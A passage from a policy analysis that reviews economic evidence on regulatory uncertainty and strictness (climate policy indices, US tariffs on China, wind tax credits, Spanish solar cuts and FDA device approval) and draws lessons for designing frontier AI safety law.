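| Volatility rises by 10% | Down 1.2–2.8% |

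The OECD policy brief *Promoting Technological Innovation to Address Climate Change* summarises this by concluding that volatility undermines half to two-thirds of the benefit of a given level of support. Put another way, if a government's research budget became 10% more volatile, the government would have to raise it by 5–7% to keep the number of patents the same.

A one percent change in the level of support has a larger effect than a one percent change in its volatility, but governments may find volatility much easier to change. A budget that alternates between generous and meagre years could be several times as volatile as a steady one with the same average, whereas few governments could afford to spend several times as much. Improving stability could therefore be more useful than raising the level of support.

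These estimates concern a subsidy, and unstable funding is different from an unpredictable legal duty. Volatility is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, since a research budget that rises every year under a published plan is volatile but predictable. The OECD brief notes that governments can change a policy without adding to uncertainty if they do so predictably, for instance through periodic adjustments as markets develop. This supports the case for contingent rules.

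The findings on flexibility support Schuett and colleagues' suggestion to set a safety goal and let developers choose the method. But the goal would need a good test, because developers might choose the cheapest methods that pass it.

*Uncertainty and Innovation in Renewable Energy*, by Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, found that higher economic and policy uncertainty led to a long-lasting fall in green energy patents across 81 countries from 1976 to 2020. The fall was larger in countries with less strict environmental rules. Perhaps strict rules give inventors enough reason to continue even when policy and the economy are uncertain. But countries with strict rules may also have steadier governments and richer companies, so a country that tightened its rules would not necessarily gain the same protection.

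### Strictness and uncertainty on one scale

Testing the Brookings claim that uncertainty does more harm than regulation requires comparing the two. Sinclair and Xie (2022) come closest to doing this in *Sentiment and Uncertainty about Regulation*, and their results suggest the opposite. They analysed 608,172 articles about regulation from seven American newspapers between 1985 and 2021. They separately measured how positive or negative the wording near each mention of regulation was and how much uncertainty it expressed.

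Unexpectedly negative shifts in tone are followed by large and lasting falls in output and employment, while increases in uncertainty about regulation have little effect or only a brief one. Sinclair and Xie concluded in an earlier version that sentiment matters more to the economy than uncertainty. Energy is a partial exception, since uncertainty about energy regulation is more strongly connected with output than uncertainty about other kinds. This may help explain why the climate study found a sizable effect even though uncertainty about regulation as a whole has little.

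van Norden (2022), in *Discussion of Sentiment and Uncertainty about Regulation*, summarises the size of the main result: a one-standard-deviation improvement in tone raises industrial production by about 0.6% after 12 months. But van Norden also notes that the result does not seem to hold when GDP, which covers services as well as industry, replaces industrial production. That is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to apply it to software companies.

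The tone of an article also differs from the strictness of the rules it describes. An article about a bank that collapsed because regulation was too lax would sound very negative, and so would one about a company under investigation for breaking a mild rule. Sinclair and Xie interpret a negative tone as a sign of a change that the people affected dislike, and people may dislike a rule because it is unclear. Some of the harm from uncertainty could therefore appear in their results as harm from negative sentiment.

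A newer index, from Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello's *Quantifying deregulation and its economic effects*, measures the direction of regulation more directly. It uses AI to separate American newspaper articles from 1960 to 2025 about deregulation from those about increased regulation. Each article's score depends on how central deregulation is to it and whether it describes a proposal, a campaign for one or a measure already in force. Unexpected rises in the index increase investment, productivity, profits and GDP.

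This is good evidence that strictness matters for investment, but it does not include a measure of uncertainty to compare with strictness. It also does not show that deregulation was worthwhile, because share prices and profits can rise after a government removes a safety rule even if the public later pays for an accident. The index moves about eleven months before a similar one based on official documents, which suggests that investors and companies often have time to respond to a change in direction before it becomes law.

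None of these studies compares the strictness of a set of rules with their predictability. Sinclair and Xie compare uncertainty with tone, Nowzohour and Noailly compare it with attention, and the OECD researchers compare the size of a subsidy with its volatility. The climate study codes the direction of policy only to remove it. Comparing a standard deviation of one index with a standard deviation of another also doesn't help a legislator, who needs to know what each change would cost.

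A better scale would be how much extra strictness a company could bear in return for certainty. In the earlier data-centre example, the company waited when the two possible rules left the centre worth 115 on average, but it would have built under a settled rule that left the centre worth just over 100. Certainty was therefore worth nearly 15 in extra compliance costs, at least to a legislature that wanted prompt construction. To estimate this for real companies, researchers would need to know what each possible rule would cost a company and how likely the company thought that rule was. Researchers could survey developers about both, though companies that hoped to influence the law might not answer honestly.

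### From climate rules to AI safety rules

Climate policy often creates the market in which clean-technology companies sell. Before wind power became cheap, a wind farm might make a profit only because the government taxed its competitors or subsidized it. AI safety rules mostly add costs to a market that already exists, since people would pay for a capable chatbot whether or not the law required its developer to test it. Uncertainty about safety law therefore puts a smaller share of a developer's revenue at risk, unless the law might forbid the model altogether. So the 75% figure should not be applied to investment in new models.

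Clean-technology companies worry that policy will become milder, so a government can reassure them by committing to strict rules. Frontier AI developers worry that policy will become stricter, and a government would most easily reassure them by promising restraint. Advice to provide certainty can therefore favor strict rules in one industry and restraint in the other, so evidence that clean-technology firms need stable policy is not an argument for mild AI law.

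Companies that make AI safety products are in much the same position as clean-technology companies. A firm that tests models for dangerous abilities, or builds hardware to stop thieves from copying them, may have few customers unless the law requires developers to buy such products or services. Its investors would want that requirement to be strict enough to create demand and secure enough to last, and the environmental studies suggest that both would help. This is probably the most useful lesson for AI from the clean-technology research, since much of the progress in AI safety may depend on such firms and on safety teams inside the large developers.

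The climate study covers companies of all kinds, including many for which climate policy is mainly a cost, so it is a better guide to how uncertainty affects AI developers. But its 2% average does not reflect how the companies most like them responded. Oil producers and utilities, which climate rules target directly as AI safety rules target frontier developers, increased investment and cut research when uncertainty rose. A legislature that relied on the average might expect uncertainty to slow AI developers down, when it could instead lead them to release models sooner and spend less on safety research.

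Slower investment might not make AI safer either. Climate policy uncertainty reduces emissions by reducing economic activity, while emissions per unit of output stay the same or rise slightly. Gavriilidis and colleagues compare this with a theoretical model by Fried, Novan and Peterman, in which a predictable carbon tax achieves the same fall in emissions at much lower cost. By analogy, uncertainty about AI law might reduce the number of new models without making any of them safer, while a settled requirement could make the models themselves safer.

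The carbon tax is a weaker analogy for how to design that requirement. A carbon tax works well because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and officials can measure emissions. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. A predictable AI rule must therefore rely on something measurable that only partly tracks danger, such as training compute or a test score, so it would lose some of the cost advantage that economists find for a predictable carbon tax.

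## Investment after tax, trade and subsidy shocks

A natural experiment can sometimes separate the effect of uncertainty from that of strictness, which a news index cannot do. It is an event that companies did not cause and that affected only some of a group of similar companies. Suppose investment rises from 100 to 108 at the affected companies and from 100 to 113 at the others. The estimated effect of the event is 8 − 13 = −5, even though investment rose in both groups. Subtracting the change at the unaffected companies removes the effect of a recession or boom that would have moved both groups.

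The comparison fails if something else happened to the affected companies at the same time. It also measures the effect of the whole event, and an event that makes policy less certain often makes it stricter on average too. The most useful cases for frontier AI are therefore those where the rule in force stayed the same and only expectations about its future changed.

### A tariff threat that ended

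China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 comes closest. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) examines its effect on Chinese exports to the United States. Since 1980 the United States had charged China the same low tariffs as most of its trading partners, but only on a temporary basis. In the 1990s, after the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress voted every year on whether to end this treatment, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to end it three times. China never lost the low tariffs, which averaged 4% in 2000, but without them its exporters would have paid an average of 31%. WTO membership made the low tariffs permanent, while the tariffs in force fell by only about 0.3 percentage points between 2000 and 2005.

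All Chinese exporters faced the annual vote, but some had much more to lose from it. Handley and Limão measure this for each of about 3,200 industries as

share of export profit at risk = 1 − [(1 + threatened tariff) ÷ (1 + current tariff)]⁻³

The exponent reflects how readily American buyers would switch to other suppliers. An exporter whose tariff rose from 4% to 31%, the two averages, would lose half its profit. The average share of profit at risk was 30% in the third of industries with the least to lose and 64% in the rest. If the threat had held exporters back, exports in the second group should have grown faster once the threat ended. Between 2000 and 2005, exports rose to roughly 3.2 times their 2000 level in the first group and 3.9 times in the second.

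Several checks make other explanations less likely. China's exports to the European Union and Japan did not grow unusually fast in the industries with the most at risk, so the cause was probably not a change inside China. American imports of the same goods from other countries did not surge either. Taiwan joined the WTO a month after China but had never faced an annual vote, and its exports show no such pattern. The faster growth became statistically significant only in 2002, and it appeared only in industries where starting to export is costly, as the theory of waiting predicts.

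Handley and Limão estimate that removing the threat raised China's exports to the United States by about 38%, which accounts for over a third of their growth in this period. But removing the threat also lowered the average tariff that exporters could expect. Under the model's assumptions, the long-run average tariff before 2002 was about 12%, compared with the 4% in force. To separate the effect of this lower expected tariff from the effect of reduced risk, they calculate what would have happened if the United States had instead guaranteed a tariff equal to the long-run average, removing the risk without lowering the expected tariff. This accounts for 71% of the effect on exports, and the remaining 29% comes from fixing the tariff below that average.

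The study also estimates that ending the threat increased exports by as much as a permanent tariff cut of about 5 percentage points would have. Chinese companies would therefore have exported as much under a guaranteed tariff of about 9% as they did under a 4% tariff that might rise to 31%. For decisions to start exporting or to upgrade technology, the equivalent guaranteed tariff is about 14%. So these exporters would have accepted a rule two or three times as strict in return for certainty. This is the best evidence that a legislature can trade strictness for predictability, though companies would accept less extra strictness to escape a milder threat.

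The main weakness is that nobody observed how likely exporters thought the high tariffs were. Handley and Limão's estimates imply a chance of about 13% a year. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) used monthly data and estimated only 3.2%. Putting 3.2% into Handley and Limão's formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the average direct boost to exports from about 35% to about 11%. The 71% figure is also less certain than the overall result, because it depends on how likely a permanent agreement seemed beforehand, which the export data don't show.

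The monthly data also show a pattern that annual data cannot. American imports from China rose before each year's decision on whether to renew the low tariffs, and fell after the renewal. Buyers had been stocking up in case tariffs rose. VoxChina's *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* compares this to Londoners who hoarded Nutella before a Brexit deadline and ate it when the deadline moved. The threat of a policy change can increase purchases of anything a company can store, even while it discourages investment that takes years to pay off. AI developers who feared a limit on chip purchases would have a similar reason to buy early.

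The evidence also concerns exports rather than spending on buildings or equipment. Handley and Limão infer investment from the model, though their finding about industries with high entry costs makes the inference reasonable.

From 1990, as VoxChina's *Trade-Policy Dynamics* explains, people increasingly saw the low tariffs as something the United States could withdraw as a sanction. Supporters of that threat lost leverage when the low tariffs became permanent. Handley and Limão estimate that the change also reduced sales and employment at American manufacturers by a little over 1%, while consumers gained from lower prices. The threat of strict AI law might similarly push developers to adopt safety measures that no law yet requires. If so, a promise of restraint would encourage investment partly by removing that pressure.

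### New threats to trade

Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union created a threat to trade, whereas China's WTO entry had removed one. British exporters still had their existing access to EU markets but no longer knew what would replace it. *Uncertainty about Future Policy Changes Could Be Harming the US Economy* (Krol 2020) summarises two studies of what followed. Crowley, Exton and Han found that fewer British firms started exporting to the EU and more stopped. Graziano, Handley and Limão found that Britain and the EU traded less, and that Britain exported fewer products to the EU. These results match the Chinese case but are harder to interpret, because the vote made higher trade barriers likely as well as creating uncertainty about policy.

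Krol also studied American trade policy under President Trump's first administration. A newspaper-based index of trade policy uncertainty averaged 92 from 1985 to late 2016 and 453 over the next three years. Controlling for tariff levels in a statistical model, Krol found that higher uncertainty reduced US imports, exports and foreign investment in the United States. This evidence is weaker than the Chinese case because it relies on an index and has no unaffected group for comparison. The model also controls only for tariffs in force, not for the higher tariffs that companies expected. The effects of uncertainty and higher tariffs are even harder to separate in the US tariff changes of 2025, because tariffs rose sharply as future tariffs became harder to predict.

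### Tax changes in calm and uncertain times

Uncertainty may also change how companies respond when a government makes policy milder. *Investment Responses to Tax Policy Under Uncertainty* (Guceri and Albinowski, 2020) compares two nearly identical tax reforms in Poland. Polish firms normally deducted the cost of machinery from their taxable income over about seven years. From 2007, firms with yearly turnover below €800,000 could deduct it all at once. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the government raised the limit to €1.2 million. For a machine costing €35,000, immediate deduction was worth about €1,560, or 4.5% of the price.

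Guceri and Albinowski compared firms somewhat below each limit with firms somewhat above it. After the 2007 reform, eligible firms invested about 8% more than the others. After the 2009 reform, the average response was smaller and estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from either zero or the earlier response. The results were clearer when firms were divided by how much their monthly sales had been fluctuating. Those with steadier sales invested about 12% more, while those with more volatile sales showed no detectable response.

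Firms with volatile sales may have differed in other ways. About 25% of them were construction companies, compared with 4% of the steadier firms, and the crisis hit construction hard. The pattern remained after Guceri and Albinowski controlled for conditions in each sector, profits and foreign trade. But the uncertainty was about customers and sales, while the tax break itself was permanent and easy to understand. The study therefore shows that uncertainty about sales can weaken a good incentive, but it doesn't show the effect of uncertainty about the incentive itself.

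In 2003 the United States cut taxes on dividends and capital gains, and researchers found no statistically significant effect on investment. *Capital Tax Reforms with Policy Uncertainty*, by Ábrahám, Brendler and Cárceles‐Poveda, models companies that think the government may repeal the cut in any period, and finds that this doubt is enough to explain the missing effect. The model doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the tax cut having little effect on investment even without that doubt, but it fits Rodrik's argument that companies discount a mild policy they expect to lose.

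*Real Effects of Tax Uncertainty* (Jacob, Wentland and Wentland, 2021) studies uncertainty about how officials will apply existing law. Companies often claim deductions that the tax authority might reject. From 2010 the US Internal Revenue Service required companies with at least $100 million in assets to list these doubtful claims on a new form, and over the next four years it lowered the threshold to $10 million. The form did not change what anyone owed, but companies expected it to bring more audits.

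According to a summary from George Mason University, where Kelly Wentland teaches, companies just large enough to file the form delayed major investments, such as new plants, by an average of 4.5 months compared with companies just below the limit. The delay was 18 months compared with companies that never had to file. The university also reports that investment fell by about 5.3% overall, while spending on research, hiring and acquisitions did not change.

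The 4.5-month figure is more convincing than the 18-month one because the companies that never had to file were also the smallest, and small companies may have recovered from the recession differently even after adjustments for size. A company that expects more audits also expects to pay more tax, so some of the fall in investment is a level effect. But the effect was strongest among companies with larger doubtful claims or less transparent accounts, where one would expect the form to matter most.

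The delay matters for AI law because a simple disclosure duty caused it. A requirement to report a model's test results could make developers hold back, even if it looks mild and predictable, when they cannot tell whether officials will respond to a bad result with a phone call or an order to withdraw the model. A legislature could reduce this problem by stating what officials may do with the information, without asking developers to report any less.

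### Support with an expiry date

The US government has supported wind power since 1992 with a tax credit for each unit of electricity that a wind farm produces in its first ten years. To qualify, a wind farm originally had to start operating before the credit's expiry date. Congress repeatedly let the credit approach or pass that date before renewing it for another year or two. Construction boomed before each deadline and collapsed after it. *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment* (Barradale, 2010) argues that the collapses do not show that wind power needed the credit to survive, although many people took them as proof.

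In an earlier version of the paper, Barradale explains the collapses through contracts. Most wind farms needed a long-term agreement with an electricity utility before banks would lend to them. Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. The developer can sell at 3 cents if the credit is certain, but needs 5 cents if it is certain never to return. When nobody knows, the banks assume it won't return, so the developer still needs 5 cents. The utility refuses to pay that, because the developer would keep the extra 2 cents if Congress renewed the credit. They therefore don't sign a contract, even if the utility values the power at 6 cents and would have signed had it known whether the credit would be renewed.

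A contract with two prices, one with the credit and one without, would solve the problem. Barradale reports that utilities avoided such contracts, partly because they did not want to show Congress what they would do without the credit. One utility did request two sets of bids in 2005. The two sets differed by exactly the value of the credit, which supports the account of who gained from it.

Up to the earlier version of Barradale's paper, Congress had made every late renewal retrospective, so no wind farm had gone without the credit. Construction therefore collapsed because of doubt about the subsidy, not because of its absence. But the certainty of no subsidy would not have been better for the industry. A utility that valued the power at 4 cents would have signed with the credit but never without it. Respondents to Barradale's 2006 survey thought on average that about a third as many projects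 would go ahead if the credit disappeared for good. Only 8–9% of the conference attendees contacted took part, and many worked in the industry, so the figure is rough. It still suggests that uncertainty postponed some projects that a permanent end to the credit would have cancelled.

*The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty* (Chen, 2024) uses the rush to build wind farms before the credit's deadlines to estimate how much developers doubted its renewal. Chen has no comparison group of wind farms without a deadline, so the estimate relies on changes in the rules over time. Late in 2015 the government announced the credit's terms through 2019, and it later gave projects up to four years after the expiry date to begin operating. Chen assumes that developers in this period did not doubt renewal, and uses their behaviour to estimate what building a wind farm cost them. Chen then attributes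 any extra rush in earlier years to doubt about renewal, and estimates that developers deciding in 2011 saw only about a 30% chance that Congress would renew the credit.

Chen then simulates what would have happened if renewal had been certain. There are 53% fewer new projects in 2011 and, on average, 24% more in each of the next seven years. Developers who wait do so for about three and a half years, and the total number of projects over the whole period hardly changes. In this case, uncertainty therefore led developers to invest earlier, which is a possibility in Hassett and Metcalf's model of sudden tax changes. Investment figures for 2011 alone would have made uncertain policy look successful.

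The rush was still costly, because turbines were quickly becoming cheaper and more powerful. If renewal had been certain, the same number of projects would have had 6.3% more capacity and produced 8.7% more electricity. Chen estimates the total gain to society at $5.9 billion, so a government that guaranteed the credit could have made it about 9% smaller without leaving society worse off.

Giving developers more time to finish, as was done for wind projects, could reduce the rush to release AI models before an exemption ends. A law could let developers who had registered a model by the deadline complete their tests afterwards without losing the exemption.

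Chen also separates the effect of the spread of possible outcomes from the effect of a lower average. In one simulation, the odds of renewal stay the same, but developers learn the result before they have to decide. This recovers only 14% of the loss from uncertainty. The other 86% comes from developers expecting a smaller subsidy on average. Handley and Limão attribute most of the effect in their case to risk, which is compatible with Chen's result because the threats differed. A developer who sees a 70% chance of losing a subsidy mainly faces a lower expected subsidy, while Chinese exporters faced a much less likely but severe loss. In addition, Chen measures social welfare and keeps the possible outcomes unchanged, while Handley and Limão measure exports and remove the spread altogether. The share of the harm from "policy uncertainty" that comes from the spread of outcomes therefore depends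 on the case and on how it is measured.

### Terms changed after construction

A wind farm that met the deadline could count on the credit for ten years, but owners of solar plants in some European countries had no such security. In November 2010 Spain cut the payments for new solar plants by up to 45% but did not change the payments for existing plants. According to Electricity Forum's *Austerity pulling the plug on green subsidies*, a second decree just before Christmas limited the hours for which existing plants could claim the subsidy. The Spanish solar industry's lobby group estimated that the limit reduced these plants' payments by about 30% and would force many owners to default on their debts.

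Other European governments besides Spain's also made retroactive changes. In 2012 the European solar industry's association complained about such measures to the EU's energy commissioner, including new charges in Bulgaria for access to the electricity grid. pv magazine's *EU solar industry calls for action against retroactive subsidy changes* (2012) quotes its argument that these measures raise the cost of capital for private investors. The association had an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose a solar plant costs 100 and has to repay this over 20 years. If investors want a 6% return, the plant must earn 8.7 a year. If they want 8% because the government has already broken a promise, it must earn 10.2. The government would then have to pay about 17% more for the same plant.

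*The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (Sendstad et al., 2021) studies retroactive subsidy changes across the EU between 2000 and 2017. Comparing countries that changed the terms for existing plants with countries that did not doesn't isolate the effect of those changes, because governments tended to cut when support had become expensive and public money was short, and investment might have fallen in those conditions anyway. Spain also cut support for new plants only weeks before it cut support for old ones. A drop in Spanish solar investment after 2010 would therefore combine the effects of a less generous policy, a weak economy and the loss of trust.

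Governments should sometimes apply new AI safety rules to existing models, because some dangers come to light only after release. Spain withdrew payments on which investors had based their borrowing, whereas a government that orders a developer to fix a dangerous model breaks a promise only if it had promised to leave the model alone. The lesson for governments is to avoid promises that will be hard to keep. A smaller subsidy that Spain could have afforded for 20 years might have served investors better than the generous one it abandoned. Similarly, a developer might be better off with a law that lets the government order repairs under published conditions than with a complete exemption that will be repealed after the first serious accident.

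### Elections as dated uncertainty

Elections offer another kind of test because many countries fix their dates years in advance. A recession cannot cause a scheduled election, but it can cause more newspaper articles about policy uncertainty. Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, found that corporate investment in 48 countries was 4.8% lower in election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions and companies' growth opportunities. They attribute this to companies waiting for the election result.

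Krol points out a drawback of this method: policy uncertainty exists all the time, not only around elections. The 4.8% is therefore the difference between more and less uncertain years, not the full effect of uncertainty. Governments may also delay contracts or change their spending before a vote, which would affect investment for reasons other than uncertainty.

Policy can also remain uncertain after an election, because the result shows who will govern but not yet what they will do. According to IESE Business School, uncertainty about tax policy rose at American companies after the 2016 election, and companies with more uncertainty cut investment relative to others. Some managers were sure that taxes would fall, while others doubted that any change would last. Uncertainty fell overall when Congress passed a tax law the following year, but it stayed high at many companies. An AI developer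 waiting for an election to clarify safety law might similarly have to keep waiting after the vote.

Investment can return to normal after an election without companies making up what they put off. A company that usually invests 100 a year and invests 95 in an election year has to invest 105 in some later year to catch up. Stokey's model predicts such a boom, and Gulen and Ion found one after rises in the news index. But the election-year figure alone can't show how much of the missing investment companies eventually made.

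### Lost and delayed investment

The answer to whether investment was lost or delayed differs with the kind of change.

| What changed | Main case | Effect | Lost or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat ended | US tariffs on China | Exports about 38% higher | Lost for as long as the threat lasted |
| Officials became harder to predict | US form for doubtful tax claims | Major projects 4.5 months later, investment down 5.3% | Some of each |
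| Support neared its expiry date | US wind tax credit | A rush, then a collapse | Mostly moved in time, with worse turbines |
| Terms changed after construction | Spanish solar plants | Payments to owners down by about 30% | Existing plants already built, later investment at risk |
| A vote approached | National elections | Investment down 4.8% | Probably delayed, at least in part |

The tariff threat has the largest well-measured effect, partly because the possible increase was severe and the threat had no end date. Congress voted every summer, but a vote to keep the low tariffs settled the matter for only a year. An exporter who waited for lasting certainty would have waited more than a decade. A single scheduled vote on an AI bill should do less harm than yearly votes on an equally strict bill.

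Retroactive cuts probably did the most damage to the investors they hit, who had already built and could no longer protect themselves by waiting. They may also have done the most damage to later investment, but this is less certain because their effect is hard to separate from the effects of the weak economy and the cuts for new plants. The expiring wind credit affected the number of projects least, though it wasted considerable technology.

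In each case the harm depended on how bad the feared outcome was. Once the threat had gone, Chinese exporters with little to lose from the vote grew more slowly than those with more to lose. Wind developers rushed because many relied on the credit for much of their profit. This fits the bad news principle, under which a legislature encourages investment most by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be.

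## Approval and compliance regimes in other industries

A higher tariff or a lost tax credit makes a project less profitable, but a regulator that refuses a licence can make it worthless. Companies that make medical devices or build nuclear plants have faced that risk for decades, and some proposals would extend it to frontier AI developers. European privacy law lets companies start without approval, but they must meet a long list of duties, and regulators can fine them heavily if they don't.

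### The first medical device of its kind

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices since 1976. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, need premarket approval, a strict route in which the company must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of device companies that put the average cost of this route at $75 million.

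The FDA's approval process for medical devices is hard to predict. Drug companies normally run three standard phases of trials, but devices differ so much that the FDA has no general rule for what a device trial should look like. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

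In a chapter of *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), later published as the journal article *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern tells Acorn's story and measures how much longer approval takes for the first device of its kind. The data cover 847 FDA-approved high-risk devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow categories by design and use, such as silicone breast implants. In each category, Stern compared the first device with the first one submitted after its approval, and found that approval took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer for the first device.

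Almost all of the improvement in approval time came with the second device, and later ones were not approved noticeably faster. For a first device that costs $94 million to develop, Stern estimates that having that capital tied up for 7.2 months costs about $6.7 million. The delay is also long compared with the 3.8 years that a first device typically has the market to itself.

Drugs show the opposite pattern. The first drug for a disease took 19.3 months on average, compared with 23.5 months for all drugs. Being new doesn't always slow a product down, and the more standardised process for drugs may partly explain why.

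This is the study that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen rely on when they argue that ambiguity slows first-of-their-kind devices. But Stern measures delay, which is not the same as uncertainty. A company that knows it will wait an extra seven months can plan for it, much as it would plan for a known fee. Approval times for first devices had an average of 21.5 months and a standard deviation of 16.8 months. For all devices the figures were 18.1 and 15.8. Going first thus raised the average by 19% but the spread by only 6%. To the company, a regulator that is unsure what to ask for looks mostly like a slower regulator, so much of the harm is a level effect. (The spread is large in both groups, though some of it reflects differences between devices that companies could foresee.)

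### Unfamiliar technology or unfamiliar paperwork

A first device might take longer to approve because the FDA doesn't understand the technology, or because nobody has settled what an application should contain. Stern used heart devices to try to separate these explanations. The FDA sometimes opens a new category for a familiar technology with a changed design, as it did for implanted defibrillators with two electrodes instead of one. The first device in such a category is formally new, but the FDA already knows how it works.

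The first devices in a category still took 5 to 7 months longer to approve after Stern accounted for whether the FDA had already approved a device with the same function. Being the first with a given function did not seem to add to the delay. Stern concludes that technological novelty is largely unrelated to approval time, but the evidence is weak because there were only eight functions to compare. The margin of error on one of the main estimates runs from about 12 months faster to 10 months slower, so unfamiliar technology could still have a large effect.

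The evidence on paperwork is better. Between 2008 and 2010 the FDA published four documents explaining how it would judge certain heart devices. Approval became faster in all four groups:

| Device | Average months before guidance | Average months after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other stents | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Catheters for treating irregular heartbeats | 14.3 | 9.4 |

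Stern then matched each application with two similar ones for devices that never received guidance. In this comparison, guidance cut approval times by 6.1 months, or 41%.

The estimate is based on only 15 applications submitted after guidance appeared. Those applications are also recent, and Stern excluded recent years from the main data because only the fastest approvals from those years would have shown up by then. Matching applications from similar years reduces this problem but may not remove it.

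The effect of guidance is hard to separate from the effect of experience, because agencies tend to write guidance once they have some experience. The FDA explained its criteria for drug-coated stents in 2008, after companies had submitted five and it had cleared four. Reviewers might have become faster by then even if they had published nothing. Stern found a similar drop after leaving out the first two devices in each group, so experience is less likely to explain the whole effect. Telling companies what to submit probably accounts for some of the six-month drop.

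If so, this is a rare case where a regulator could reduce the burden on companies without asking for less evidence. But Stern doesn't examine whether devices approved after the FDA issued guidance were as safe as earlier ones, so the study can't rule out that the agency also became more lenient.

### When nobody has gone first

Under an AI licence, the first developer to submit a model with a new and dangerous ability would, like the first maker of a new type of device, have to wait while the regulator learned how to assess it. Its rivals would then benefit from what the regulator had learned. In the device industry this seems to discourage companies with little money. Small private firms made up about 10% of first entrants and 19% of later ones under one of Stern's definitions, although the samples are small and the difference is only marginally significant. Frontier developers can more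 easily afford a seven-month delay, but they may lose more from it because a competing model could overtake theirs in that time.

How the agency defines its categories could matter as much as how quickly it works. If it treated every generation of models as a new category, every application would be a first application, and the industry would never get the faster reviews given to later devices. The agency could instead carry over its earlier findings about whatever has not changed. For example, a developer that has already shown how it protects its models from theft might only need to report changes to that system.

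An AI regulator would also have to issue guidance much sooner than the FDA did for drug-coated stents. The FDA received its first application in 2002 and published its criteria six years later. If an AI agency took that long, its guidance would explain how to test models that were no longer in use. Stern suggests that companies work with the regulator early in development so that it can write standards before the first formal application. That seems sensible for AI too, but developers who helped write the standards would have an interest in making them easy to pass.

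An agency can't say exactly how it will judge an ability that no model has yet shown, but it can say which documents it wants, who will read them, how long each stage will take and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Stern's results suggest that this procedural information is valuable even when the technology is new.

Guidance will not help a company that lacks the expertise to follow it. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* uses Stern's distinction to study medical software, which is closer to AI than a stent. It finds that a lack of knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market, and that companies need new skills to monitor their products after release. They would have to pay for those skills even if every rule were clear.

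### What happened when device rules became milder

The FDA has also changed how strictly it regulates some devices, which allows a more direct measure of the effects of strictness. It puts high-risk devices in Class III, moderate-risk devices in Class II and low-risk devices in Class I. Rogers compared established device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that stayed in the same class.

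The FDA moved twelve types of medical device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. The manufacturer of a Class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average, compared with $75 million for Class III. Patents and new device submissions rose by at least 140% relative to comparable types. The number of new companies entering rose by 600%, but from a low base of one new company per device type every ten years.

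These large effects count against the idea that strictness matters little as long as companies know what to expect. But moving a device to Class II also changes predictability, because companies can more easily foresee whether a device will count as equivalent to an existing one than whether officials will accept a trial of something new. The companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Lack of money doesn't easily explain this gap, since company size was unrelated to experience in these data. Part of the strict regime's burden was probably that companies didn't know how to satisfy it.

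The changes were hard to foresee. The FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses to Class II. Investment rose after an unpredictable decision because the decision was favourable and companies had reason to think it would last.

Moving devices to Class II did not clearly harm patients. Serious injuries and deaths showed no consistent, statistically significant change, but Rogers's preferred estimate suggests a sizable rise in hospitalisations. With only twelve device types, a real increase in harm could easily go undetected.

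More surprisingly, for devices that moved from Class II to Class I, where companies mostly just register, hospitalisations fell by 61–71% compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected, and prices for procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Rogers's explanation is that companies could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA rules, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this. Large companies, which have the most to lose in court, improved the most. And safety did not change when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose makers had not had this defence.

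So the milder regime was safe partly because courts took over some of the regulator's work. Lawsuits would be a weaker safeguard against an AI catastrophe, because a company can pay only as much as it owns, and a very dangerous model could do many times more damage than that. Rogers notes the same problem with small device makers, which can escape large claims through bankruptcy, and suggests requiring them to carry insurance.

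Easing the rules also appears riskier for newer devices. Using a linear fit, Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes it less safe unless it has been in use for at least about 30 years. The number is rough, but the pattern is plausible because companies and regulators have by then seen most of the ways the device can fail. Frontier models are far from that point, and each generation may fail in ways that earlier ones did not.

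### Faster approval and worse products

Europe long approved medical devices under more lenient rules than the United States, so patients there could often get new devices earlier. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) examined whether earlier access justified less testing. Testing delays new products and makes them more expensive to introduce, but it also helps doctors learn which ones work. Grennan and Town estimated a model that weighs these effects, and could not distinguish American policy from the policy that would bring the greatest total benefit to buyers and producers. They found that Europe could have gained from more testing, even after accounting for the added delay and expense.

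The FDA has a programme that speeds up its review of breakthrough medical devices. *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of these devices have already harmed patients, who will probably have limited remedies in court because federal approval blocks many state-law claims. Johnson would make it easier to sue and have the FDA supervise the devices more closely during the programme and afterwards. The injuries alone don't show that the programme does more harm than good, because patients also die waiting for devices that work. But combining quicker review with protection from lawsuits weakens two safeguards at once, and an AI licence could do the same if it shielded the developers of approved models from liability.

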